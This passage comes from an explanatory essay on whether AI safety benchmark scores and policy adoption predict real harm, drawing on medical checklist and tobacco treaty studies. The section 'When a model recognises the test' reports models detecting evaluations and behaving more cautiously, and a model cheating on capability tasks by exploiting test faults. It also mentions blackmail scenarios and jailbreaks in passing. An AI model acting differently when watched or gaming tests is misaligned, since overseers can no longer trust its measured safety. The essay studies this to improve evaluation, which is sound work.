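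Raman and colleagues also describe an experiment with health workers that measured a surrogate and a harder outcome for the same intervention. The workers thought more highly of notes they had made with a language model's help (the surrogate), but they were no better at deciding which patients needed tests for conditions such as malaria (the outcome). Again, this is only one pair of effects.

### Collecting evidence from safety changes

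A developer could gather trial-level evidence for a safety score during its ordinary work. For each round of refusal training, for example, it could record the effect on the score and then run an A/B test between the models with and without that training. It would count misbehaviour in both groups over the same weeks, so that a change in users' requests would not be mistaken for an effect of the training.

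By the standard sample-size formula, a developer would need about 550,000 replies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40 to 30 bad replies per 100,000. Detecting a fall from 2 to 1 per 100,000 would take about 2.4 million. These rates seem realistic, given OpenAI's figures for hate and extremism. A large chat service could collect that many replies, but grading them would be expensive, and the developer would have to repeat the comparison for every change in the collection.

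The developer also has to decide in advance which changes belong together. Schultzberg constructs an example with two types of change. Within each type, a change's effect on the score doesn't predict its effect on the outcome, but one type has higher average effects on both. When he pools the two types, R² is 0.81. This risk is especially high in comparisons between very different models. If newer models are better at almost everything, their scores and outcomes will rise together, but that is little evidence that the score will predict the effects of the next round of safety training on a single model.

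The collection should include changes that scored badly on the evaluation. Companies often run an A/B test only after a change has passed an informal check, so their records leave out many low scores. This can make the relationship between evaluation scores and deployment outcomes look stronger than it is. In an example from Schultzberg, the correction for noise removes too much variance from such records, and a true R² of 0.6 is estimated as 1.

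The developer should also use separate conversations to measure the score and the outcome, so that the same chance errors don't affect both, as they do in drug trials. In Schultzberg's simulations, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors in the two measurements made a true R² of 0.6 look like 0.98. When measuring safety, it would also help if people independently checked some of the deployment conversations, because an automated grader may make the same mistakes in the test and in deployment.

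A safety team would also have to adapt the release rule. The rule for the support agent limits the chance that a change fails to help, regardless of whether the resulting loss is tiny or disastrous. A 10% chance of a slight increase in rude replies might be acceptable, but a 10% chance of the model giving more help with violent crime is not.

When a developer releases changes based on their scores alone, it no longer measures the outcomes of those changes. The relationship between scores and outcomes may then break down unnoticed, for instance because developers have learned to satisfy the judge without helping users. Schultzberg simulates a company that considers 150 changes per period. From the seventh period on, large score gains no longer bring better outcomes. The company still releases about 19 changes per period without an A/B test, and 31% of them fail to help users, although its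 release rule is meant to limit that share to at most 10%. It continues to run A/B tests on changes with middling scores, but these tests reveal the problem in only 1.7% of the simulations.

His remedy is a randomised audit, in which the company still runs A/B tests on a random sample of the changes that have cleared the threshold. This need not delay releases, because most users can have the new version while a small random group keeps the old one. When the company audits 40% of these changes, it detects the breakdown in 96% of the simulations, typically three or four periods after it begins. With a lower audit rate, detection would take longer, and in AI safety, harmful versions would stay in use in the meantime. A developer that releases only a few changes based on their scores would have to audit most of them to learn much, and would then gain little by skipping the other tests.

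## What a safety score measures and which harms it can rule out

Most people who judge a safety score have only the score and a description of the test, with no data linking the score to deployment outcomes. They can still check whether the test measures safety, whether the model behaves differently when it is being tested, and whether the test is large enough to detect the harm they care about. Passing these checks does not make a score a validated surrogate, but a score that fails them is unlikely to become one.

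### What the benchmarks look for

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviews 210 benchmarks. Of these, 170 (81%) test only for known problems, using triggers that their designers chose in advance. Another 33 search for new examples of known kinds of failure, and only 2 look for problems nobody had foreseen. About two thirds of the 210 use a single prompt and answer, although real conversations are often longer. The reviewers coded the benchmarks by hand and treat these counts as rough.

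They also found that 166 benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on a pass rate. A rude reply then lowers a model's score as much as instructions for making a weapon. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

A pass rate also doesn't account for how often users make each kind of request. On one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. The reviewers multiplied each failure rate by the share of such requests in a public collection of real conversations. They estimated about 1 failure per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hate, a much larger relative difference than between the benchmark failure rates. The calculation assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses benchmark prompts.

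### The same answers under different graders

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied five benchmarks whose harm categories all come from AI companies' usage policies. Each benchmark has a set of prompts and a scorer, meaning an AI judge and its grading instructions. The researchers collected answers to every prompt from 13 open models, then had all five scorers grade the same answers. These are the results for the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions:

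| Scorer | What it counts as unsafe | Answers graded unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | almost any answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | specific and convincing help | 45% |
| HarmEval | anything that raises an ethical concern | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | a serious breach of usage policy | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | specific harmful details | 12% |

Any of these standards might suit some purpose, but a reader who sees only "12% unsafe" or "97% unsafe" could not tell that both describe the same answers. Across the whole experiment, changing the scorer moved the unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did for 8 of the 13 models, a result Khan and Hadfield-Menell call suggestive.

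The choice of benchmark mattered less for models at the extremes. The safest model stayed in the top three places under every combination compared, but one model adapted for finance ranged over nine places. A benchmark may therefore be good enough to identify a very unsafe model but a poor way to choose between two average ones.

The researchers also checked whether categories such as "privacy" mean the same thing in different benchmarks. If they do, a benchmark's privacy ranking of models should match other benchmarks' privacy rankings more closely than it matches its own rankings for other harms. Four of ten categories passed this check, fraud by the widest margin and the other three by less than 0.01. For privacy, the average correlation was 0.29 between benchmarks and 0.69 with other harms in the same benchmark. A model's privacy rank therefore depended more on the choice of benchmark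 than on anything specific to privacy. The analysis is exploratory, and the benchmarks' prompts may cover different aspects of privacy.

A developer has to keep both the prompts and the scorer fixed to compare scores over time. Similarly, kidney researchers found that a small change in how they measured GFR slope made it a much weaker surrogate.

### Whether refusal is a single trait

A combined score can also hide differences between kinds of harm. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examines HELM Safety, a public leaderboard that combines five sets of tests. Four of the sets seem to measure whether models refuse harmful requests. In three of these, the 81 models on the leaderboard passed between 92% and 94% of prompts on average, so the tests barely distinguish one model from another. Researchers call such tests saturated, meaning that they may once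 have been useful but can't register much further improvement.

The fourth set, HarmBench, had an average pass rate of 67%. The analysis used 398 of its 400 prompts: 199 direct requests for harmful help, 99 requests within a longer scenario and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. A model that failed only the copyright prompts would score 75%, and so would a model that passed all of those but failed 100 of the others, although only the second would be helping with dangerous requests.

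The researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing, to test whether one trait could explain the real results. The method assigns each model an ability and each prompt a difficulty, then uses them to predict which prompts a model will pass. The researchers hid a fifth of the results and predicted them from the rest. With a single ability per model, the best version gave the hidden results a typical probability (geometric mean) of 72%. With a separate ability for each of the three kinds of prompt, this rose to 77%.

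Copyright prompts account for much of the difference. Whether a model reproduces a protected text depends largely on what it memorised in training, which has little to do with whether it will help criminals. When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright prompts, using a separate ability for each of the other two kinds of prompt raised the typical probability only from about 75% to 76%. They conclude that HarmBench does not measure a single trait, and the evidence is strong for the full set of prompts. But someone who mainly cares about dangerous requests could remove the copyright prompts and get a fairly coherent score. All of these results depend on two AI judges, whose mistakes would affect the pattern.

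### Safety or general capability

Even a coherent score may measure something other than safety. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues popularised the term "safetywashing" for presenting gains in general capability as progress in safety. They found, according to Khan and Hadfield-Menell's summary, that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. A developer could then raise its safety score by training a more capable model, and a funder could credit safety research with an improvement that would have happened anyway.

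Because of this correlation, a higher score is weak evidence about the effect of safety work, and greater capability may create new risks that the benchmark doesn't measure. The correlation does not prove that a benchmark is bad, because a more capable model may be better at recognising danger.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined this on benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that take actions with software tools. They tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One benchmark, R-Judge, shows a model 571 records of what an agent did and asks whether each is unsafe. The correlation with general knowledge, as measured by the MMLU exam, depended on how the researchers scored the answers:

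- for the benchmark's headline score, F1, it was 0.76;
- for average accuracy on safe and unsafe records, it was 0.71;
- for the share of safe records that the model correctly judged safe, it was 0.16.

A program can also get a higher F1 than some real models by calling every record unsafe. F1 combines recall, the share of unsafe records that a model catches, with precision, the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so this program has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527), or 0.69. Five of 21 real models scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

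In tests of behaviour, the correlation between safety and capability was weaker and less consistent. More knowledgeable models behaved somewhat worse in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information (a correlation of −0.44), but the correlation shrank to −0.16 in a larger sample of 40 models. For resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, the correlation was 0.08 among 21 models and 0.34 among 41. The 2024 finding perhaps applies best to exam-like tests, in which a model has to recognise danger.

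Capability can also distort a score in the opposite direction. AgentHarm tests whether an agent completes harmful tasks, and an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Among the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score. Yet it judged almost every safe record in R-Judge to be unsafe, and it was among the worst at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the data it read. It may have scored well on AgentHarm partly because it was not capable enough to complete the harmful tasks.

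AgentHarm scores correlate with resistance to jailbreaks, another measure of the same kind of behaviour. After adjustment for general knowledge, the correlation was 0.72, although the interval was wide (0.17 to 0.97). This suggests that both tests measure willingness to help with harmful requests. Wang and colleagues describe all their analyses as exploratory, and one of their early correlations disappeared in a larger sample. Among the first seven models, those that did better on AgentHarm tended to do worse at recognising safe records, with a correlation of −0.64, but among 18 models the correlation was 0.02.

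### When a model recognises the test

An AI model receives the test as input, so it may detect that the situation looks artificial and behave differently than it would with a real user. A patient's cholesterol level, by contrast, does not depend on whether the patient knows about the blood test. Some people's blood pressure does rise in a clinic because they are nervous, but doctors can measure it again at home.

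Models from at least two developers recognise tests. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, October 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when researchers were testing it. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that in 16% of samples OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that it might be in an alignment test. The figure for a version of GPT-5.5 was 43%.

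That drop is hard to interpret because the figures include only test awareness that models put into words. GPT-5.6 Sol may have recognised fewer tests, or mentioned fewer of those it recognised. OpenAI warns that such reasoning may not stay visible in a model's chain of thought, the notes it writes while working on a problem.

The newest evidence comes from a system card, the safety report that developers usually publish when they release a model. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's November 2026 card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and performed similarly on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz thinks the similar scores may mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time.

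Suppose, for illustration, that a model misbehaves in 5% of real conversations and in 5% of tests that it doesn't recognise, but in only 1% of tests that it does. If it recognises 40% of tests, the measured rate is 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 5% = 3.4%. If its successor recognises 80% of tests and is otherwise identical, the measured rate falls to 1.8%, although users are no safer. If the successor instead scores 3.4% and still misbehaves in 1% of recognised tests, its rate in unrecognised tests would have to be 13%, since 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 13% = 3.4%.

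A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would elsewhere, so awareness alone does not make a score wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses "metagaming" for reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. It reserves "oversight gaming" for cases where the model acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. To correct a score, a developer would need to know how much the model's behaviour differs between recognised tests and real use. Developers can measure this difference for common misbehaviour by counting cases in deployment. There may be too few cases to do this for rare misbehaviour, which is where developers depend most on tests, so awareness causes the most trouble there.

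Capability tests have a related problem. When METR (2026) tried to measure how well GPT-5.6 Sol could complete software tasks, it detected cheating (exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods) more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. Its estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it identified and counted these attempts. If a developer bases its safeguards on a model's measured abilities, that uncertainty affects the decision.

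### How rare a harm a test can detect

Suppose a test measures the right thing and the model treats it like real use. The test may still be too small. If a model gives a harmful answer to a share p of prompts, the chance that n independent prompts produce no harmful answers is

(1 − p)ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. A model that answers all of them safely could still have a harm rate above zero on such prompts. Kaur finds the highest rate, p, that is reasonably compatible with this result by setting (1 − p)⁵²⁰ equal to 5%, which gives p = 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A model with a rate above this 95% upper bound would have less than a 5% chance of answering every prompt safely. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives a quick approximation of the bound.

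The same formula gives the number of prompts needed to catch a model with a particular harm rate. Kaur calls it false certification when such a model passes with no harmful answers. To keep the chance of this below 5%, a tester needs 299 prompts if the true rate is 1 in 100, but about 30,000 if it is 1 in 10,000:

| True harm rate | Independent prompts needed | Chance of a clean result with 520 prompts | Chance with 2,100 prompts |
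|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.5% | below 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 59% | 12% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 95% | 81% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99.5% | 98% |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries would complete it without a failure about four times out of five. If users made a million similar requests a day, that model would give about 100 harmful answers.

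A milestone is usually an improvement, and detecting an improvement takes more data than putting an upper limit on a single model's harm rate. Suppose safety training halves the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%. Even with the more lenient one-sided test, a developer needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 23%. Developers who use small tests will therefore miss many real improvements, and some of the gains they report will be due to luck.

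### Prompts that resemble each other

These calculations assume that each prompt provides separate information. Benchmark designers often write many variations on one template, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the rest, so a tester learns less from ten variations than from ten unrelated prompts.

Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in groups of 10 with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9, and the test would be equivalent to about 520/1.9 = 274 independent prompts. The upper bound on the harm rate would rise from 0.57% to about 1.1%, and the test would have fewer than the 299 independent prompts needed to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 100. In groups of 25 with the same correlation, the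 520 prompts would be equivalent to only 153. Kaur notes that this adjustment is approximate for rare events, though a more exact model also shows that clustering makes a misleading clean result more likely.

Test awareness can act as an extreme form of clustering. If a model is careful whenever it recognises a test, this affects all of its answers, so thousands of extra prompts in the same recognisable style add very little information.

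### From test prompts to real users

The upper bound of 0.57% applies to prompts like those in the test. To apply it to deployment, a developer needs some reason to think the model responds to real requests in the same way. A model might refuse every harmful request in a single message but comply after a long conversation. If a test contains only single messages, a clean result puts no limit on how often the model fails in long conversations, however many prompts the test has.

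Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. On two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as much as they resembled the real queries. This is unsurprising, since most users are not trying to cause harm. A comparison with requests from people who are trying to cause harm would be more important, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of these.

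Test prompts can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra warns that error rates on its difficult prompts do not represent ordinary use. It also cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. A difficult test can still be useful for comparing models, as long as the developer does not present its failure rate as a forecast of ordinary use.

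A developer can link a test to deployment by drawing prompts from real conversations, or by checking whether past changes in the score predicted changes in misbehaviour. Both methods work better for ordinary users than for a few determined attackers, whose requests may be rare and unlike any on record.

### What safety scores are good for

Kaur disagrees with some critics' conclusion that these problems make safety benchmarks nearly worthless, and the arithmetic supports Kaur's view for common harms. If the prompts in AdvBench are independent, a model with a harm rate of 0.5% is about 14 times as likely to pass all 520 of them as a model with a rate of 1%. Passing them all is therefore fairly strong evidence for the lower rate.

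For rare harms, a failure is more informative than a clean result. Suppose testers want to know whether the harm rate is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 20,000. A clean result on 520 prompts is only 1.03 times as probable at the lower rate, so it barely helps them tell which. A single harmful answer is almost twice as probable at the higher rate. If testers can reproduce that answer, they have also shown that the model can give it, and no number of clean results could disprove that.

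A failure can also lead directly to a repair. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version of the model, with OpenAI's separate filters switched off, rarely refused requests related to biological misuse. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every one. Versions with the full safeguards had refused them throughout. The failure was clear evidence of a flaw in the model itself, but the later perfect score is weaker evidence that the flaw is gone, because OpenAI knew by then what SecureBio was testing.

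A few attempts by skilled testers can provide more evidence than thousands of fixed benchmark prompts. Suppose a team that adapts its approach as it goes can get harmful answers from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine (0.9/0.1), because the team would fail against 90% of acceptable models but only 10% of unsafe ones. Kaur calculates that a tester would need about 4,400 fixed prompts to get as much evidence about a harm rate of 1 in 1,000.

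If a team would fail against 15% of acceptable models and 10% of unsafe ones, its failure reduces the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of only 1.5. To estimate these rates, the team needs to try its methods on models it already knows to be acceptable or unsafe. Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report how often their methods succeed on a model with a known problem. A hundred prompts also count as only one trial if each is based on the last answer.

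### Claims a score can and cannot support

| Result | Claim it can support | Claim it cannot support alone |
|---|---|---|
| No harmful answers to 520 independent prompts | The harm rate on prompts like these is below 0.57%, with 95% confidence | The harm rate among real users is below 0.57% |
| No harmful answers to 2,100 prompts, for a harm that may occur once in 10,000 | The harm is not common on prompts like these | The model does not cause this harm |
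| A clear drop in failures with the same prompts and scorer | The new model fails less often on this kind of prompt | Fewer people will come to harm |
| A higher average across several kinds of harm | The model does better on this mixture | The model is safer for each kind of harm |
| Two models with different scores from different scorers | Each model's result by its own scorer's standard | The model with the better score is safer |
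| A better score from a more capable model | The model does better on this test | Safety work caused the improvement |
| An unchanged score from a model that recognises more tests | Measured behaviour under test has not changed | Behaviour with real users has not changed |
| One harmful answer that testers can reproduce | The model can produce this answer | How often real users will receive it |

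## Testing whether policy adoption reduces harm

When a state passes an AI safety law or a company signs a code of practice, supporters often count the adoption as the milestone. To treat it as a surrogate endpoint, they would need evidence that adopting such rules reduces harm, and most AI rules are too new to provide it. Health policy has a longer record, in which researchers have counted deaths and smokers after hospitals and countries adopted rules. The results vary a lot, even when the rule is the same.

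### A checklist for surgeons

The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist has 19 items that a surgical team confirms aloud, such as the patient's identity and whether someone has given antibiotics. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) describes a study that introduced the checklist at eight hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The study followed 3,733 patients before the change and 3,955 after it. The share of patients who died in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

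Britain's National Health Service began a nationwide surgical checklist programme within weeks. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after adoption. The adjusted risk of death went from 0.71% to 0.65% (odds ratio 0.91, confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03). Complications hardly changed, going from 3.86% to 3.82%.

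The Ontario result rules out anything like the near-halving of deaths in the 2009 study, but it is compatible with a fall of up to a fifth. The gap has several possible explanations. Neither study had a comparison group, so other changes over time could have affected both. Staff in the eight hospitals may have been more careful because they knew researchers were studying them. Urbach and colleagues also point out that when thousands of hospitals adopt checklists, some will improve by chance, and those hospitals are more likely to publish their results.

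Another possibility is that many Ontario hospitals often reported using the checklist without actually completing it. They reported using it in 92% of operations at first and in at least 98% after June 2010. *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, in The Hospitalist, describes an editorial in which Leape, a Harvard researcher, doubted such figures. Australian studies give his doubts some support. *Use of surgical safety checklists in Australian operating theatres* (2017) found 86% completion in medical records but 27% when observers watched in the operating theatres. *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!*, by Brown, Bermingham and colleagues, found 100% compliance in one hospital's records but 3.5% by observation.

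Lower mortality among patients whose teams completed the checklist does not establish that the checklist prevented deaths. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where teams completed it in 39% of operations. Compared with the period before the checklist, the odds of death were 77% lower for those patients and no lower for the rest. But staff may skip steps in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die anyway. This individual-level association has the same weakness as those between surrogate endpoints and outcomes in medicine.

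### Comparing adopters with everyone else

A better approach is to ask how much more adopters improved than similar places that did not adopt. Researchers call this difference-in-differences. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017) used it in South Carolina, where 14 hospitals completed a voluntary checklist programme and 44 did not. The risk of death within 30 days of surgery changed as follows between 2010 and 2013:

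- hospitals that completed the programme: 3.38% to 2.84%, a change of −0.54 percentage points
- other hospitals: 3.50% to 3.71%, a change of +0.21 points

The estimated effect is −0.54 − 0.21 = −0.75 percentage points, or about 7.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The study reports this as a 22% difference.

This calculation assumes that without the programme, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the groups were changing in parallel beforehand, and in South Carolina they were. Harvard University's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths* describes a twelve-step programme that included small-scale tests and coaching. A hospital whose managers complete all twelve steps may well be improving in other ways too, so the assumption could still be wrong.

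Random assignment deals with this problem, and it is possible even when everyone will eventually adopt the policy. In a staggered design, places adopt at different times, and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, drew lots to decide the order in which five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals would start using the checklist, three to four weeks apart. Excluding operations where the team skipped part of the checklist, complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Including those operations, the drop was 7.5 percentage points instead of 8.4. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could easily be chance.

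Staggered adoption can mislead researchers if a policy's effect grows over time. Suppose one state adopts a rule in 2025 and its injuries fall by one per 1,000 people every year. A second state adopts the rule in 2026 and its injuries also fall by one per 1,000 that year. A researcher who compares the two states' changes in 2026 will find no difference and may conclude that the rule does nothing. The researcher needs to compare the second state with places that haven't adopted the rule yet.

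Scotland probably has the best evidence that a national surgical checklist policy saved lives. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* describes a study by Ramsay and colleagues (2019) of all admissions to Scottish acute hospitals from 2000 to 2014. The surgical death rate had been almost flat, then fell by 0.069 percentage points a year while hospitals introduced the checklist, a relative reduction of 36.6%. Patients who did not have surgery showed no such improvement, so better hospital care in general is an unlikely explanation. However, the checklist was part of a wider safety programme, and other parts of that programme may explain some of the decline.

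| Place | What came with the checklist | Comparison group | Relative fall in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cities | Local leaders, training, feedback on weak areas | None | 47% |
| Ontario | Public reporting, no required team training | None | 8% (may be chance) |
| South Carolina | Twelve-step programme with coaching | Hospitals that did not complete it | 22% |
| Norway | Standard lectures and materials | Specialties still waiting | 38% (may be chance) |
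| Scotland | National safety programme | Non-surgical patients | 37% |

All of these hospitals had adopted a surgical checklist, so adoption alone could not predict whether deaths would fall by a tenth or by half. Deaths fell least in Ontario, where the government required reporting but not team training. That fits the view that implementation matters, although 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals reported some special effort or educational programme.

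The table also shows why adoption is difficult to use as a surrogate. Trial-level validation depends on variation in the surrogate, but a hospital either adopts a checklist or doesn't. A graded measure, such as the share of operations in which observers see every step completed, would be more promising.

### A treaty against smoking

The World Health Organization's tobacco convention, which countries adopted in 2003, commits its members to measures such as higher taxes, smoke-free public places and limits on advertising. Many studies show that these measures reduce smoking where governments fully implement them, but two large studies disagree about whether the treaty itself made a difference.

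In *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019) used data from 71 countries that account for over 95% of the world's cigarette consumption. They mainly used an interrupted time series, in which researchers fit a trend to the years before a policy and look for a break afterwards. Cigarette consumption per adult was already falling worldwide, and it fell no faster after the treaty was adopted in 2003. The result was the same when they looked for a break after the start of negotiations, or after the year the treaty became binding in each country.

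They also forecast each country's cigarette consumption from its economy, politics and tobacco industry. After 2003, adults in high-income countries smoked over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than forecast, while adults in low- and middle-income countries smoked over 500 more. This could happen if companies respond to strict rules in one country by selling harder in another. A treaty can therefore affect countries that never joined it, which leaves researchers without a clean comparison group.

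*Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention* (Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues, 2024) used the same general method but reached the opposite conclusion. In 170 countries, ten years after ratification, the share of people under 25 who smoked was 7.5% lower than expected from earlier trends (interval 4.5% to 10.6%). Among people aged 45 to 59, the quit ratio, which is the share of current and former smokers who have quit, was 1.8% higher than expected.

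Paraje and colleagues left out China, but that probably doesn't explain why the studies disagree, because Hoffman and colleagues got the same global result when they excluded China too. The studies measured different outcomes, and a treaty could discourage teenagers from starting without much effect on total cigarette sales for years. Paraje and colleagues also extended curved trends ten years into the future, where a small change in the curve makes a large difference. By their method, youth smoking in high-income countries was 11.5% above the predicted level, which is an implausible effect for an anti-smoking treaty.

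Governments' actions after ratification seem to matter more than ratification itself. In the 23 countries that raised the tax share of cigarette prices by at least 10 percentage points, youth smoking ended up 21.8% below the earlier trend, compared with 7.1% in countries with smaller increases or none. Paraje and colleagues do not credit taxes alone, since governments that raise them may be trying harder in general. According to HealthDay's *Global Tobacco Control Treaty Has Reduced Smoking Rates*, only 28% of the member countries in one study had fully smoke-free public areas, and only 13% had advertising bans. *Accelerated adoption of smoke-free laws after FCTC, but effect is fading* (Glantz, 2015) reports that ratification sped up smoke-free laws, but that the effect wore off.

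### From adoption to harm

For adoption to reduce harm, people have to comply with the rule, compliance has to change what they do, and the change has to make someone safer. Researchers can measure each stage separately:

| Stage | Surgical checklist | Tobacco convention | AI safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | The hospital introduces the checklist | The country ratifies | The law takes effect or the company signs |
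| Compliance | Observers see the team complete each item | The government passes and enforces the measures | The company publishes the required documents, reports incidents and admits auditors |
| Changed conduct | More patients get antibiotics on time | Fewer people smoke | The company tests more, fixes a safeguard or delays a release it would otherwise have made |
| Less harm | Fewer complications and deaths | Less lung cancer and heart disease | Less misbehaviour in deployment, and fewer injuries and losses |

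Compliance with a law does not show that the law changed a company's conduct. A company that already publishes a safety framework may comply with a new law requiring one without doing anything differently. To measure the law's effect on conduct, researchers need to know what the company would have done without it.

Measuring how practice changes after a policy is adopted also helps explain changes in harm. Haynes and colleagues tracked six surgical safety steps, such as counting sponges after the operation. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2% to 56.7%, an increase of 22.5 percentage points, while the death rate fell by 0.7 points. Much of that fall probably came from something other than the six steps, such as better teamwork, the presence of researchers or luck. If the extra patients who received all six accounted for the whole fall, full compliance would have prevented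 about 3 deaths per 100 of them (0.7/22.5), but only 1.5 per 100 patients were dying at baseline. Part of this discrepancy may arise because some patients gained a few steps without reaching six, or because some were at unusually high risk.

A funder who sees only adoption has to guess at all three later stages, and the errors can compound.

### AI rules in late 2026

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models gives companies a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. In the White House accord of September 2026, AI companies made voluntary commitments to the US government. Adoption is easy to confirm in all three cases, but checking compliance requires comparing what companies publish with what they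 do, as the observers in the Australian operating theatres did.

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of a think tank that lobbies for AI regulation, cites SaferAI ratings in which the best company, Anthropic, scored 35%. A company that combined the best practices of all its competitors would score 59%. According to the essay, companies rarely report incidents, and the AI Act may bring no meaningful penalties even for plain violations. The ratings suggest that companies could do much more, but a single round of scores can't show whether any rule has changed what they do. To test that, researchers would need ratings from before and after each rule, ideally by people who don't know which companies signed up to it.

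Changes in company behavior are better documented for US export controls on AI chips. After the government restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply with the limits and sold the new versions there. This was not the change the government wanted, and a year later the Commerce Department banned the modified chips too.

A reporting law makes harm harder to measure because it also changes how much harm people record. Suppose a company has 100 serious incidents a year and reports 20 of them. After a law takes effect, it has 80 incidents and reports 48. Reports have more than doubled even though incidents have fallen by a fifth. Researchers could avoid this problem by sampling conversations or insurance claims in the same way before and after the law.

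Comparing places is difficult too. If a company sells the same model everywhere, a change it makes because of California's law also reaches users in Texas, so they can't serve as a comparison group. Comparing companies makes more sense, but there are very few of them.

### What six companies can show

Suppose three of six companies adopt a rule, and researchers measure the change in each company's rate of serious incidents over the following year:

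- adopters: −40%, −35%, −30%
- non-adopters: −20%, −10%, +5%

All three adopters improved more than any of the three non-adopters. Researchers can use an exact test to judge whether this could be luck. If the rule had no effect, the six changes would have been the same whichever companies adopted it. There are 20 ways to choose three companies from six, and only the actual choice gives the adopters such a large advantage. The one-sided p-value is therefore 1/20, or 0.05, which is the smallest possible with these group sizes, however large the improvement. If researchers also count differences in the opposite direction, as they usually do, the minimum is 0.10.

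A single company can change the result. If the first non-adopter had improved by 32% instead of 20%, two of the 20 choices would favour the adopters at least as strongly as the real one, and the p-value would be 0.10. In a simple model with normally distributed changes, the test has only about a 26% chance of reaching a p-value of 0.05 if the rule improves adopters' results by one standard deviation of the usual variation between companies, and a 62% chance if it improves them by two.

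As with drug trials, more data on each company would not make up for having so few companies. The Norwegian checklist trial had a similar limit because it introduced the checklist to only five specialties in a random order. There were 120 possible orders, so a test based on the order alone could not give a p-value below 1/120, or 0.008. Haugen and colleagues reported a p-value below 0.001 for complications because their analysis treated each operation as independent.

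The exact test also assumes that adoption was random, but companies choose whether to sign a voluntary code, and the more careful ones may be more willing to. If all six sign at once, there is no comparison group.

A government could learn more by staggering a requirement. For example, a regulator with too few auditors to inspect six companies at once could audit all six one at a time, in random order. There are 720 possible orders, so the smallest possible p-value would be about 0.001. The regulator would have to measure outcomes the same way at all six companies from the start, and the early audits would have to take effect before the later ones began.

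### Rules that stop serving their purpose

Even full compliance may not reduce harm if the rule regulates the wrong thing. A law usually regulates something officials can check, such as a type of device, as a proxy for what legislators care about. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a law article, calls it governance misspecification when such a proxy fails to serve the law's purpose.

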